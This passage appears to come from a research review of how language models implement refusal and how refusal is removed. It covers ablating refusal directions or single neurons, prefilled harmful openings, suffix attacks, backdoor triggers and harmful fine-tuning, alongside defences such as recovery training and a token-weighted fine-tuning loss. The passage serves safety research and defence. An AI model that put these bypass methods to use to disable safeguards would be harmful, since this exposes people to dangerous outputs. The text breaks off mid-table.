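Some of the additional directions carry information that refusal depends on. In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) found such directions by measuring how safety training changes a model's activations. They trained Llama 3.1 8B further to refuse jailbreaks, which are harmful requests in disguise, and recorded activations before and after. At each layer they fitted a linear map, Wx + b, from the old activations to the new ones. They then split the change, W − I, into perpendicular directions, ordered by how much each contributes to it.

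The largest direction predicted whether the model would refuse. Smaller directions tracked how harmful requests were disguised. One responded to words such as "imagine" and "hypothetical", and another to mentions of ChatGPT, which are common in role-playing jailbreaks. Removing one of the small directions at layer 14 stopped the model from refusing prompts from one jailbreak method, but it still refused others. Removing the largest direction at layer 25 eliminated the refusal the model had learned in this training. Pan and colleagues also suppressed most of the smaller directions while leaving the largest intact, which also reduced refusal.

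The smaller directions each help the model recognize a different kind of harmful request, but they all rely on a single shared mechanism to produce refusal. Removing one of them stops the model from refusing one kind of request, while removing the shared mechanism stops it from refusing any of them. Additional smaller directions are useful for recognizing harm, but they don't give the model another way to refuse. The method finds only what training changed, so it would miss any ability to recognize harm that the model already had.

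Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, more directly separated recognizing harm from refusing. They compared activations at the last token of the request with activations at the last template token, just before the reply. The useful cases were harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. At the end of the request, the activations for accepted harmful requests were close to those for other harmful requests. By the end of the template, they were close to those for other accepted requests, most of them harmless. The activations thus reflected whether the request was harmful at the end of the request, and whether the model would refuse just before the reply.

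The difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests, measured at the end of the request, gives a harmfulness direction. Zhao and colleagues found that its cosine similarity with the refusal direction is only about 0.1 in Llama 2. Adding either direction can make a model refuse a harmless request, so they designed a test in which the two should have opposite effects. They asked the model whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" or "No" as the possible answers. For a harmless request such as making a cake, the model's usual answer is "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed it to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

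This is good evidence that the two directions do different things, but "refusal direction" may be a misleading name for one of them. A reader of Zhao and colleagues' online summary pointed out that answering "No" to a question is not the same as declining to answer it. Zhao and colleagues agreed that the refusal direction may work at a shallow level, by making the model produce words of refusal. They also found that some jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal while the model's activations still represent the request as harmful.

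A model can recognize harm and still comply, so recognition of harm is currently a poor candidate for a second refusal pathway. It could become part of one if training connected it to refusal by another route. *HARC* (2026) tries to tie the harmfulness and refusal directions more closely together, but it aims to resist hostile prompts, not fine-tuning or changes to the weights.

### Different kinds of refusal

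A model also refuses requests for different reasons. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared correct refusals in Llama 3.1 8B with over-refusals, such as declining to translate a sentence because it mentions poison gas. Ablating one refusal direction cut the refusal of harmful requests from 68 to 20 per cent but reduced over-refusal less, which makes it a poor fix for over-refusal.

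The reason appears to be that over-refusal has no single direction. Wrongly refused prompts had activations close to those of other prompts for the same task, such as translation or sentiment analysis, and the direction from answered to refused prompts differed by task. On average, that direction had a cosine similarity of 0.41 with the harmful-refusal direction at layer 17. Maskey and colleagues also needed more dimensions to account for 80 per cent of the variation among over-refusals than among correct refusals, though this may be partly because the over-refusals covered several tasks. Still, steering that took account of the task removed over-refusal entirely and disturbed correct refusal less than the single direction did.

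Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, computed directions for 11 categories, including hate speech, professional advice, incomplete questions and requests that treat the model as a person. Most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6. Yet adding any of them made the model refuse harmful and harmless requests alike. The directions differed mainly in how they made the model refuse. One produced remarks about being a machine, and another produced moral objections.

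Removing directions gave less uniform results. In Gemma 2 9B, removing any single category's direction turned at most 14.1 per cent of refusals into non-refusals, while removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories turned 81.1 per cent. The figures for the mixed direction were 87.1 per cent in Qwen 7B and 69.5 per cent in Llama 3 8B. A test that ablates a direction computed from one kind of refusal can therefore leave much of the refusal behaviour intact, and an experimenter could mistake what remains for a backup that no single direction can remove.

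Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to explain the overlap. These are separate networks that express an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. The 11 categories shared a small core of features, and each added its own for style or subject. Different directions can therefore be different combinations of the same features.

### From thousands of neurons to one

Finding a refusal direction in the residual stream does not show which components write it. Some researchers have traced refusal to particular attention heads. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, studied MLP neurons in Llama-2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. They compared each model before and after preference training for safety, and ranked the neurons by how much their activations differed. Then, as the earlier version generated answers, they replaced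 the activations of its top-ranked neurons at each token with those of the safety-trained version.

Replacing about 20,000 neurons, between 2.9 and 5.7 per cent of the total, gave the earlier version more than 90 per cent of the later version's safety performance. Replacing random sets of the same size had no effect. When Chen and colleagues repeated the training with five random seeds, they found nearly the same neurons each time.

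Chen and colleagues measured safety with a model that scores how harmful an answer is, so the neurons they identified contribute to safer answers in general, not only to refusals. These neurons do not form a separate safety module, since many of them also mattered for helpfulness. When the researchers gave the shared neurons the activations of a model trained to be helpful, answers became more helpful and less safe.

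The choice of neurons also depends on how they are defined. *SafeSeek* (2026) contrasts this approach with one that looks for neurons that are active on harmful requests and inactive on harmless ones. A neuron that already detected harm before safety training might meet the second definition but score low on the first.

In *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment in Large Language Models*, Kazemi, Chegini and Safi (2026) bypassed refusal in seven Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 models, with between 1.7 and 70 billion parameters, by interfering with a single MLP neuron in each. The attack's average success rate on JailbreakBench was 91.7 per cent, compared with 93.1 per cent for ablating the refusal direction throughout the network. It lowered MMLU scores by 8.8 points on average, but a gentler version succeeded almost as often and lowered them by only 0.6 points.

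The two results, 20,000 neurons and one, are compatible because a behaviour can take thousands of neurons to produce but only one to stop. Chen and colleagues counted the neurons needed to supply safe behaviour to a model without safety training, while Kazemi and colleagues looked for a single neuron that could stop that behaviour in a model that had it.

Safety training does not seem to create these neurons. Kazemi and colleagues found that the same neurons in four Qwen3 models already responded differently to harmful and harmless prompts before safety training. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo* reports something similar for directions. Directions from late in pretraining could already steer the finished model a little, though those from after pretraining were much more effective. Safety training probably connects an existing representation of harm to refusal, and that connection may depend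 on few parts of the model even where the representation is spread across many.

### What each method can establish

These experiments support different kinds of claim, and each tends to go wrong in its own way.

| Method | What a positive result establishes | Usual error |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing averages or training a probe | Correlation: activations carry information related to refusal | The prompts differ in wording or subject as well |
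| Adding a direction | Sufficiency: a push along it can cause refusal | A strong push creates activations that no prompt would |
| Copying activations from a safer model | Sufficiency: those parts together can make answers safer | Any large enough set of parts will work |
| Ablating a part | Necessity: refusal of the tested prompts depends on it | Removal damages the model in other ways |
| Ablating one direction and measuring another | Independence: neither changes how strongly the other appears | Refusal may still need both |

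Maskey and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input, to tell over-refusals from correct refusals. It was almost perfectly accurate from the first layer. They did not treat this as a finding about refusal, because the two kinds of prompt came from different datasets and used different words. A probe can detect such differences before the model has done much processing.

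Ablation avoids that problem, but setting a neuron to zero, like zeroing a direction, can disturb the model in ways unrelated to safety. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026), which studies models that handle both images and text, therefore sets each neuron to an average value. It also ablates 300 control neurons the same way and accepts a candidate only if its effect on refusal stands out from theirs. Chen and colleagues needed their random sets for a similar reason, since copying enough neurons from a safe model will always make another model safer.

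### Readable in many places, dependent on one

To see how these findings fit together, suppose a model has two refusal signals, a and b, in representationally independent directions, and refuses when a + b exceeds a threshold. Both signals equal 3 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones.

In a simple example, a model refuses when the sum of two harm signals exceeds a threshold, and a harmful request sets each signal to 3. If the threshold is 5, ablating either signal makes the model comply. If the threshold is 2, the model still refuses because the remaining signal is enough on its own. Ablation therefore shows whether the model has a backup. Probing the signals or adding to them does not, because in both cases a probe could read harm from either signal, and adding enough of either one to a harmless request would cause refusal.

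By this standard, the directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found are mostly not backups for each other. Ablating one often ended refusal even though the others remained, as with the threshold of 5. They call two directions independent if removing one signal leaves the other as strong as before, but refusal can still need both. The small directions that Pan and colleagues found are a different case, because they feed a larger direction whose loss disables them all.

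In the single-neuron experiment, Kazemi and colleagues drove the neuron against refusal, which is a stronger intervention than switching it off. In the model with a threshold of 2, forcing a down to −5 gives a total of −2, and the model complies even though b alone would have been enough for refusal. The experiment therefore establishes that one neuron can override whatever else favours refusal, but not that refusal would disappear if that neuron were only switched off.

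In Qwen3 14B, Kazemi and colleagues found three neurons that could each defeat refusal. For someone defending an open model, these are three weak points rather than three backups. Suppose an attacker has a 0.1 probability of finding each neuron, independently of the others. The attacker needs only one, so the probability of success is 1 − 0.9³, or about 0.27. If the neurons were backups for one another, the attacker would need all three, and the probability would be 0.1³, or 0.001.

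These results don't rule out backup refusal pathways in ordinary models. Most of the experiments recorded whether refusal stopped, but not how the remaining parts responded. Joad and colleagues mention earlier work on refusal features that stay dormant until others are suppressed. Mapping refusal in an intact model would miss these features.

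## Checking whether one part takes over when another is removed

Self-repair, in which other parts take over as soon as one is ablated, makes a single ablation a poor measure of importance. The ablated part looks less important than it was. A backup also looks unimportant if the experimenter ablates it alone, because it stays inactive while the first part works.

Researchers first found self-repair in tasks much simpler than refusal, and most of the evidence still comes from those tasks.

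### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 Small, which has 144 attention heads, finishes sentences that mention two people. In one example, Mary and John go to a store, and John gives a drink to someone the model has to name, with "Mary" as the right answer. The researchers measured the gap between the logits of the two names, which are the scores the model gives possible next tokens before it converts them into probabilities. Three heads, which they called name movers, copied the right name to the output. When the researchers replaced the output of all three with an average taken from sentences about other people, the gap shrank by only 5 per cent.

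Other heads had taken over, and Wang and colleagues identified the eight most influential. Four of these already behaved much like name movers in the intact model. Two copied both names equally, and the last two paid more attention to the wrong name. The group was therefore closer to degeneracy than to a set of identical spares. Wang and colleagues guessed that this backup behavior came from dropout, which switches off random parts of a network at each training step and so favors networks that still work without them.

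That guess did not hold up when McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla trained without dropout. They gave the model 1,209 unfinished factual statements, such as one about which sport a player plays. For each statement, they replaced one layer's output with its output on a different prompt, then measured how strongly each later layer pushed the model toward its original answer.

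After McGrath and colleagues ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often raised the answer's score more than before. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the most likely answer, also lowered it less once the ablated layer had stopped promoting it. At the middle layers, the two changes together restored about 70 per cent of the lost score. They suggested that training may occasionally break parts of a network by itself, which would favour networks with backups, but they did not test this.

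### How much of the loss is repaired

To put a number on repair, we need to separate two effects of a part. Its direct effect is how much its own output raises the logit of the correct token. Its total effect also includes everything that later parts do in response to it. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the difference:

self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

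Removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 would lower the correct token's logit by 0.5 if nothing else changed. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so later parts of the model offset three-fifths of the expected drop. Anyone who judged the head by the ablation alone would put its contribution at 0.2.

Rushing and Nanda ablated individual heads in several families of models on ordinary text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B. For many heads in the later layers, the parts after the ablated head compensated for its loss, but this repair was incomplete and very noisy. It could be almost full on one token and very small on another, even for the same head. Sometimes the later parts overcorrected and the model did better without the head.

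Some of this repair comes from rescaling rather than from a backup. Before producing its logits, a model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. If a removed head was writing in roughly the same direction as everything else, the stream shrinks, and dividing by a smaller number enlarges what is left. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and the rescaling multiplies the remainder by 1.02. The new logit is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, a fall of 0.31 instead of 0.5. By the definition above, 0.19 has been repaired, although no other part has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30 per cent of self-repair to this rescaling, and treat the figure as a rough indication.

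They also found what they call anti-erasure. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron, reacting to the head, subtracts 0.7, for a joint contribution of 0.3. Without the head, the neuron has nothing to cancel, so the logit falls by only 0.3 and the formula gives 0.7 of repair, even though nothing has taken over the head's job. In Pythia-160M, the neurons involved changed from prompt to prompt, and no single neuron was among the ten that contributed most to repair on more than 16 per cent of the tokens examined.

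### Repair as the release of a standing opposition

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) extended the idea behind anti-erasure to self-repair in general. They argue that the parts that seem to react to an ablation were already opposing the removed part, and that the ablation only releases this opposition.

Ahmad and colleagues asked four models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether short statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false twin that differed in one fact. In every model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for 53 to 57 per cent of the preference for the right verdict. They turned the core's signal down in steps instead of switching it off. The dose λ is 1 when the core has its normal activation, −1 when it has the activation it would have for the twin statement, and 0 halfway between, where it carries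 no information about the verdict.

An ordinary ablation also applies a dose, but the experimenter does not choose it. Suppose the core's activation is 6 for a true statement and 2 for its false twin, so the midpoint, 4, is neutral. Setting the neuron to 0 goes past the value for "false", to a dose of −2. This removes support for the right verdict and also pushes the model towards the wrong one. The same ablation would apply a different dose for another pair of statements.

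For a later part of the model, Ahmad and colleagues propose a straight-line law:

E = own + γλ

E is how much the part supports the right verdict, own is its contribution when the core carries no signal, and γ is the strength and sign of its response to the core. If own = 1 and γ = −3, then E is −2 in the intact model, 1 at a dose of 0 and 4 at a dose of −1. An experimenter who saw only the first two values would think the ablation had activated a backup. The contribution of a backup that switches on after a failure should instead stay level until the core's signal drops far enough, and then rise.

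Each part's contribution appeared to change linearly with the dose. Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then used them to predict the contributions at ½ and −½, with a median error of 9 per cent of each part's range. Of the 81 neurons and other directions they tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. They call the 52 with negative slopes counterweights. The other 16 are relays, which have positive slopes and weaken along with the core. Rescaling explained at most 4.5 per cent of the responses they checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda estimated for individual heads.

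The researchers tested only one task, which was not refusal, and read the verdict at a single token. They chose the 81 candidates because their output favoured or suppressed words about truth and falsity, so the ratio of counterweights to relays may differ elsewhere. The response was also linear only for doses between −1 and 1, and it levelled off beyond full reversal.

Ahmad and colleagues applied the same analysis to GPT-2 Small's name task. Seven of the ten heads they could reach followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. But a head can be both a counterweight and a backup. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured the backup heads' direct push towards the right name before and after removing the three name movers. The push rose from 0.57 to 1.68, while the gap between the two names' logits fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Holding the backup heads at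 their old outputs reduced the gap by a further 0.57. The push grew gradually as more name movers were removed, as the dose account would predict, and it also made up for much of their lost contribution.

The value of own is therefore the number to check when looking for a second pathway. When the core's signal is gone, a counterweight with own near zero only stops opposing the behaviour, while one with a large positive own can help produce it. Both responses can occur in one model. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads that retrieve information from earlier text, one by one, from Pythia-410M. As more were removed, backup heads contributed more, and heads that normally suppress the answer almost stopped doing so. This makes a single explanation for all self-repair less likely.

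### Refusal features that switch on after ablation

None of these experiments involved refusal. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar effect in refusal in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*. They used sparse autoencoders to split the activations of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B into features. For each of 861 harmful prompts, they collected the features closest to the refusal direction, adding more until ablating the whole set made the model answer or they reached a limit. They then tested the features in blocks of five and discarded any block that barely affected the probability of the word "I", which often begins a refusal.

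Most of the remaining features were inactive on the prompts where they seemed to matter. Prakash and colleagues therefore repeated the ablation on only the active features. The table shows how many of the 861 prompts each model answered harmfully. The counts for ablating all the features are calculated from reported rates of 33 and 70 per cent.

| | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Features found, over all prompts | 2,538 | 110 |
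| Of these, inactive where they seemed to matter | 1,656 | 77 |
| Harmful answers, all features ablated | about 284 | about 603 |
| Harmful answers, only active features ablated | 103 | 372 |
| Harmful answers, random active features ablated | 5 | 0 |

On roughly 180 prompts in Gemma and 230 in Llama, the models still refused after the active features were ablated, and stopped only when previously inactive features were ablated too. The researchers concluded that removing some features lets dormant ones switch on and compensate. This is the most direct evidence here that refusal has some backup after ordinary safety training.

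The evidence that dormant features take over is weaker for Llama than it first looks. After the active features were removed, 74 per cent of Llama's dormant features became active at the formatting tokens around the prompt, and about 97 per cent of those did so at the marker that opens the text. This marker comes before the request, and a token's activations in these models cannot depend on later tokens, so a feature that becomes active there cannot be detecting harm in the request. It might make the model more likely to refuse any request, or it might be a side effect of the ablation.

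Prakash and colleagues also forced these dormant features on during harmless requests. Gemma refused to discuss meditation on the grounds that it was illegal, so its dormant features can cause refusal. Llama produced broken sentences containing the word "no", which is much weaker evidence that its features do the same. Gemma's features also activated on a wider range of tokens, so some of them may belong to a second pathway that responds to the request. Prakash and colleagues cite a finding that autoencoders trained from different random starting points share only about 30 per cent of their features, so a second search of either model might find a different set.

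Another experiment on Gemma 2 2B provides evidence against substitution. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) examined 182 altered prompts that the model had stopped refusing. Restoring a single feature to its activation on the original prompt brought refusal back in only 27 of them (14.8 per cent), although suppressing a single feature could end refusal. The paper attributes this to refusal needing several features at once. If the features were substitutes, we would expect refusal to be hard to remove by suppressing one feature and easy to bring back by restoring one.

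Any self-repair in refusal is usually too weak to withstand a well-aimed ablation. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) reports that removing 0.1 per cent of the MLP activations in eight Llama and Qwen models reduced refusal of 100 harmful requests from between 78 and 93 per cent to between 2 and 58 per cent, with the answers still coherent. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) repeated Arditi and colleagues' ablation of a single direction on four models, and refusal fell from at least 92 per cent to at most 6 per cent. Ablating the direction at the final layer alone also ended refusal. If those models had several refusal pathways, the pathways must have either converged on that direction before the output or been too weak to produce much refusal without it.

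OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B is an exception. According to *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), ablating the direction measured at the end of the request turned only 4 per cent of refusals into coherent answers. Ablating a direction averaged over the model's written reasoning removed 88 per cent of refusals, but only by making the output incoherent. Removing one direction at a time cannot show whether GPT-OSS has backup refusal pathways or a single mechanism spread over many directions.

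### A procedure for finding substitutes

Suppose a model refuses 95 per cent of harmful requests, and an experimenter removes two parts, A and B, first separately and then together. These invented refusal rates, in per cent, show three possible outcomes.

| | A removed | B removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B are substitutes | 94 | 93 | 5 |
| Neither part matters | 94 | 93 | 92 |
| Refusal needs both parts | 6 | 5 | 4 |

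The first two rows differ only when both parts are removed. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) reports something close to the first row in a study of ten small models trained to sort. Removing certain parts one at a time lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1 percentage points, while removing them together lowered it by 43.8. In one model, removing the parts individually had almost no effect, but removing them together reduced accuracy from 73 per cent to zero.

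Removing A and B together still does not prove that there are two pathways, because a single pathway with spare capacity would produce the same result in the first row. To count as separate pathways, A and B must also each sustain refusal when every other known refusal part is disabled.

Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, since even Llama's 110 features form 5,995 pairs. Gong and colleagues offer a cheaper way to choose candidates. They remove the known parts as a group and measure how much the effect of ablating each remaining part has grown:

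growth = effect with the known parts removed − effect in the intact model

If removing a part changes the output by 0.1 in the intact model but by 1.2 after another part has been removed, its growth is 1.1 and it is a likely backup. Growth is about zero for an irrelevant part and for one that matters equally in both cases. Gong and colleagues prove that no measurement of individual parts in the intact model can reliably distinguish a fully dormant backup from an irrelevant part. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, their method scored 0.94 at finding GPT-2's backup heads, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model. The method is less reliable elsewhere. Across four kinds of mechanism, growth and measured repair agreed in 11 of 12 tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. None of the tests involved refusal.

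The experimenter also has to search for refusal directions again after each removal, because an average over the intact model's activations will miss a direction that appears only once another is gone. This means recomputing the difference in average activations between harmful and harmless prompts with the earlier directions ablated, removing the new direction, and repeating until refusal ends or no further direction affects it. Coalson and Hong build the same kind of joint removal into training.

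Each removal should be compared with a random removal of the same size. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) averaged ten random draws of heads and neurons and found that removing them barely changed the output of the heads that produce refusal. Matching size may not be enough, because removing a few important parts can do more damage than removing many minor ones. Gong and colleagues tried 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 sets whose removal caused damage closest to that from removing the name movers. Removing these sets did not reveal the backup heads, so the response was specific to the name movers rather than a general reaction to damage.

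The value used to replace a removed part also affects the result. Setting the part to zero can shrink the residual stream and produce repair through rescaling alone. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) therefore replaces each head's output with its average, which removes only what varies with the input. General ability and over-refusal also need checking at every step. Without a check for coherence, the 88 per cent result in GPT-OSS would have looked like a successful removal of refusal.

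Even a model that passes all these tests may not keep refusing after retraining. Self-repair happens within one forward pass, the single run through the layers that produces a token, while the weights stay fixed. Harmful fine-tuning, unlike ablation, can change the backup's weights. The first updates may leave a dormant backup unchanged because it has little effect on the output, but once the main pathway weakens and the backup takes over, later updates can change it too.

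Fine-tuning may damage refusal in a different place from where ablation locates it. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* compared the last layer to write the refusal direction with the depth at which refusal could be recovered after fine-tuning on a few harmful examples. The rank correlation was zero, though across only four models. *Beyond receptive fields* (2026) studied a different kind of network, one that labels each item in a sequence, and found that the effect of removing a component could differ about tenfold from the effect of retraining without it.

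## Checking how far into an answer refusal reaches, and what in training decides it

A model writes its answer one token at a time and could refuse at any point. If it can refuse only at the start, anyone who gets it past the first few tokens gets the rest of the answer, however many heads or directions contribute to refusal. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) used the term "shallow alignment" for safety training that mainly changes the first few tokens of a model's answers.

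### Where a chat model differs from its base model

Qi and colleagues compared the chat versions of Llama-2 7B and Gemma 7B with their base models, which have had no safety training. On 330 harmful requests from the HEx-PHI test set, the Llama chat model began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1 per cent of the time, and the Gemma chat model began with "I am unable" 96.7 per cent of the time.

Openings like these can make even a base model look safe. Without them, base Llama answered 68.6 per cent of the requests harmfully and base Gemma 85.4 per cent. When the researchers began each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figures fell to 2.1 and 1.0 per cent. In ordinary text, such an apology usually leads to a refusal, and the models learned to continue it that way during pretraining. Safety training can therefore produce refusals just by making a few opening words more probable.

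To see whether the chat models' training had taken this shortcut, the researchers followed both versions of each model through the same harmful answers. For a request x and an answer y, the divergence at token k is

D(k) = sum over tokens v of p_chat(v) × log[p_chat(v) / p_base(v)]

where both probabilities depend on x and on the tokens of y before k. D is zero if the two models predict the same thing. It was much higher at the first few tokens than later on, so once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model continued it much as the base model would.

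The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its opening times the probability of the rest given that opening. Suppose training lowers the first factor from 0.9 to 0.001 and leaves the second at 0.8. The probability of a harmful answer then falls from 0.72 to 0.0008, and the model looks safe in any test where it writes its own opening. But if an attacker supplies the opening, the model completes the harmful answer with probability 0.8. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the Llama chat model continued harmfully on 42.1 per cent of requests.

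One explanation for why refusal training mostly affects the start of an answer is the training data. The refusals people write for supervised training start at the beginning of the answer, not partway through a harmful one. In reinforcement learning the model generates its own answers, and once it has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces the harmful openings that the training would penalise. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds a theorem for supervised and preference training. A model tends to continue an answer the way it began, and under the paper's assumptions this keeps updates at later positions small, step after step.

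### Training a model to recover

If the data leave out refusals that start late, a developer can add them. Qi and colleagues collected 256 harmful requests x, each with a harmful answer h and a refusal r. They then trained the Llama chat model to produce the refusal after the first k tokens of the harmful answer:

loss = 0.2 × mean of [−log p(r | x, first k tokens of h)] + 0.8 × mean of [−log p(y′ | x′)]

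Half the time k was 0, which is ordinary refusal training, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. The second term preserves general ability by training on harmless requests x′ with the original model's own answers y′. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

| Attack | Original chat model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens supplied | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| First 10 tokens supplied | 51.5 | 2.9 |
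| First 20 tokens supplied | 56.1 | 3.4 |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| Optimised suffix, HEx-PHI | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| Optimised suffix, AdvBench | 65.6 | 19.0 |
| Many sampling settings, HEx-PHI | 54.9 | 11.3 |
| Many sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3 | 1.0 |

The suffix attack adds text to the end of the request to make an agreeable opening more likely. The sampling attack tries many settings for the randomness of the output and keeps the worst answer. Both work by getting the model past its usual opening. Recovery training weakened both, though the suffix attack still succeeded on almost a fifth of requests. The training also made the model diverge more from the base model at later tokens, and it reduced quality only slightly. When a judge compared the model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, it preferred the model's answers 51.8 per cent of the time before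 the training and 49.5 per cent after. All the supplied openings were shorter than the 100 tokens covered in training, so the results do not establish how the model behaves further into an answer.

### Protecting the opening during fine-tuning

Shallow alignment may also explain why a few fine-tuning updates can remove refusal. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the original chat model on 100 harmful answers, attack success rose from 1.5 per cent to 22.4 after two updates, 76.4 after four and 87.9 after six. The loss and its gradient were largest at the first few tokens, where the model's predictions also changed most.

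Fine-tuning on harmless data also did damage at the same positions. Attack success rose to 13.6 per cent after ten updates on database queries, and was only 14.9 per cent after more than 600. Qi and colleagues suspect that this happens because the chat model tends to begin answers with stock openings such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", which the new data lack. They think the large corrections that result also disturb the refusal openings.

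They therefore designed a fine-tuning loss that holds the opening in place:

loss = −sum over t of (2/β_t) log σ(β_t log[p(y_t) / p_chat(y_t)])

Here p(y_t) is the current probability of target token t, p_chat(y_t) is its probability before fine-tuning, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). The gradient for each token is the ordinary one multiplied by a weight:

w_t = 2σ(β_t log[p_chat(y_t) / p(y_t)])

The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the target token becomes more probable than it was at the start. If a token has become 100 times as probable, the weight is 0.0002 with β = 2 and 0.77 with β = 0.1. Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest, so the model's predictions for the first five tokens soon stop changing while it keeps learning the later ones. They also tried a warm-up, which gradually increases the size of the updates over the first ten steps.

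Each cell below gives the attack success rate after fine-tuning for the original Llama chat model, followed by the recovery-trained one.

| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary loss | Ordinary loss, warm-up | Early-token loss | Early-token loss, warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 88.9 / 55.2 | 89.4 / 51.5 | 29.1 / 9.4 | 4.6 / 5.2 |
| Fully obedient persona | 79.5 / 53.9 | 44.8 / 37.0 | 69.6 / 28.8 | 8.1 / 3.0 |
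| Secret trigger, absent in test | 7.6 / 3.9 | 2.7 / 2.7 | 2.7 / 1.8 | 1.9 / 0.9 |
| Secret trigger, present in test | 90.9 / 80.0 | 80.5 / 83.6 | 9.7 / 16.4 | 10.9 / 12.7 |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4 / 2.1 | 3.8 / 0.6 | 23.1 / 2.1 | 3.2 / 1.2 |
| Database queries | 15.4 / 3.8 | 3.3 / 1.5 | 2.0 / 2.0 | 3.2 / 0.9 |
| School mathematics | 3.3 / 0.9 | 2.9 / 0.9 | 3.1 / 0.3 | 2.0 / 0.3 |

When a model is fine-tuned on harmless data, much of the protection comes from the warm-up. With the ordinary loss, the warm-up cut the damage from fine-tuning on dialogue summaries from 23.4 to 3.8 per cent, while the early-token loss without the warm-up did not reduce it. When the fine-tuning data contained harmful answers, the warm-up alone did not help, but the early-token loss did, especially when combined with the warm-up.

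Results for Gemma were similar. With the early-token loss and warm-up, attack success fell from 81.6 to 1.9 per cent for harmful answers, from 83.6 to 9.1 per cent for the obedient persona and from 82.3 to 1.9 per cent for the secret trigger. Without the trigger, attack success was 2.0 per cent under the ordinary loss and 1.5 per cent under the early-token loss. Harmless data never raised Gemma's rate above 2.9 per cent.

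The new loss lowered Llama's accuracy by about four points in mathematics (from 41.7 to 37.4 per cent) and by at most 1.6 points on the other two tasks. Gemma's accuracy barely fell. In Llama, applying the weak setting of 0.1 to every token left attack success at 86.2 per cent after training on harmful answers. Applying the strong setting of 2 to every token lowered it to 0.5 per cent, but the model learned almost nothing from the mathematics data and scored 2.1 per cent. The protection therefore depends on using different settings for the opening and the rest of the answer.

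A company that runs a fine-tuning service can require its customers to use this loss, but anyone who has the weights can use the ordinary one. For an open model, the relevant result is therefore the one for recovery training alone, which reduced the success of harmful fine-tuning from 88.9 to 55.2 per cent. That is a real improvement, but the model still answers most harmful requests.

### Later work on depth

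Other training methods also reach further into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard preference training with a staged version and measured how strongly each suppressed the tokens of 200 unsafe answers. Between tokens 20 and 100, average suppression across three models was 3.3 with standard training and 9.0 with the staged version. *SAVeR²* (2026) trained models to reason about safety. These models diverged from the base model throughout their answers on safety data but very little on general data.

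*ShallowDefend* (2026) has the model assess a request, then write a token recording its decision. The divergence is spread over the assessment, peaks near the decision token and then fades. The paper argues that this removes the single weak point at the start of a refusal. However, an attacker who can write part of the output might be able to write the decision token.

Refusal can fail late in an answer even though the model still represents the request as harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) looked for signs of harm in models' activations partway through harmful answers. The signal was faint at the tokens the model had just written, but clear at the markers that open an assistant's turn when the researchers inserted them mid-answer. The signal at these markers grew clearer as the answer got longer. Zhao and colleagues had found the same gap between recognising harm and refusing, but at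 the start of an answer.

### Depth and the number of pathways

Depth is how late in an answer a model can still refuse. The number of pathways is how many sets of components can each produce a refusal at a given token. A model can be able to refuse late in an answer with only one pathway, or have several pathways that all work only at the start.

| Model | Attacker supplies a harmful opening | Attacker ablates the main refusal direction |
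|---|---|---|
| One pathway, active at every token | Still refuses | Complies |
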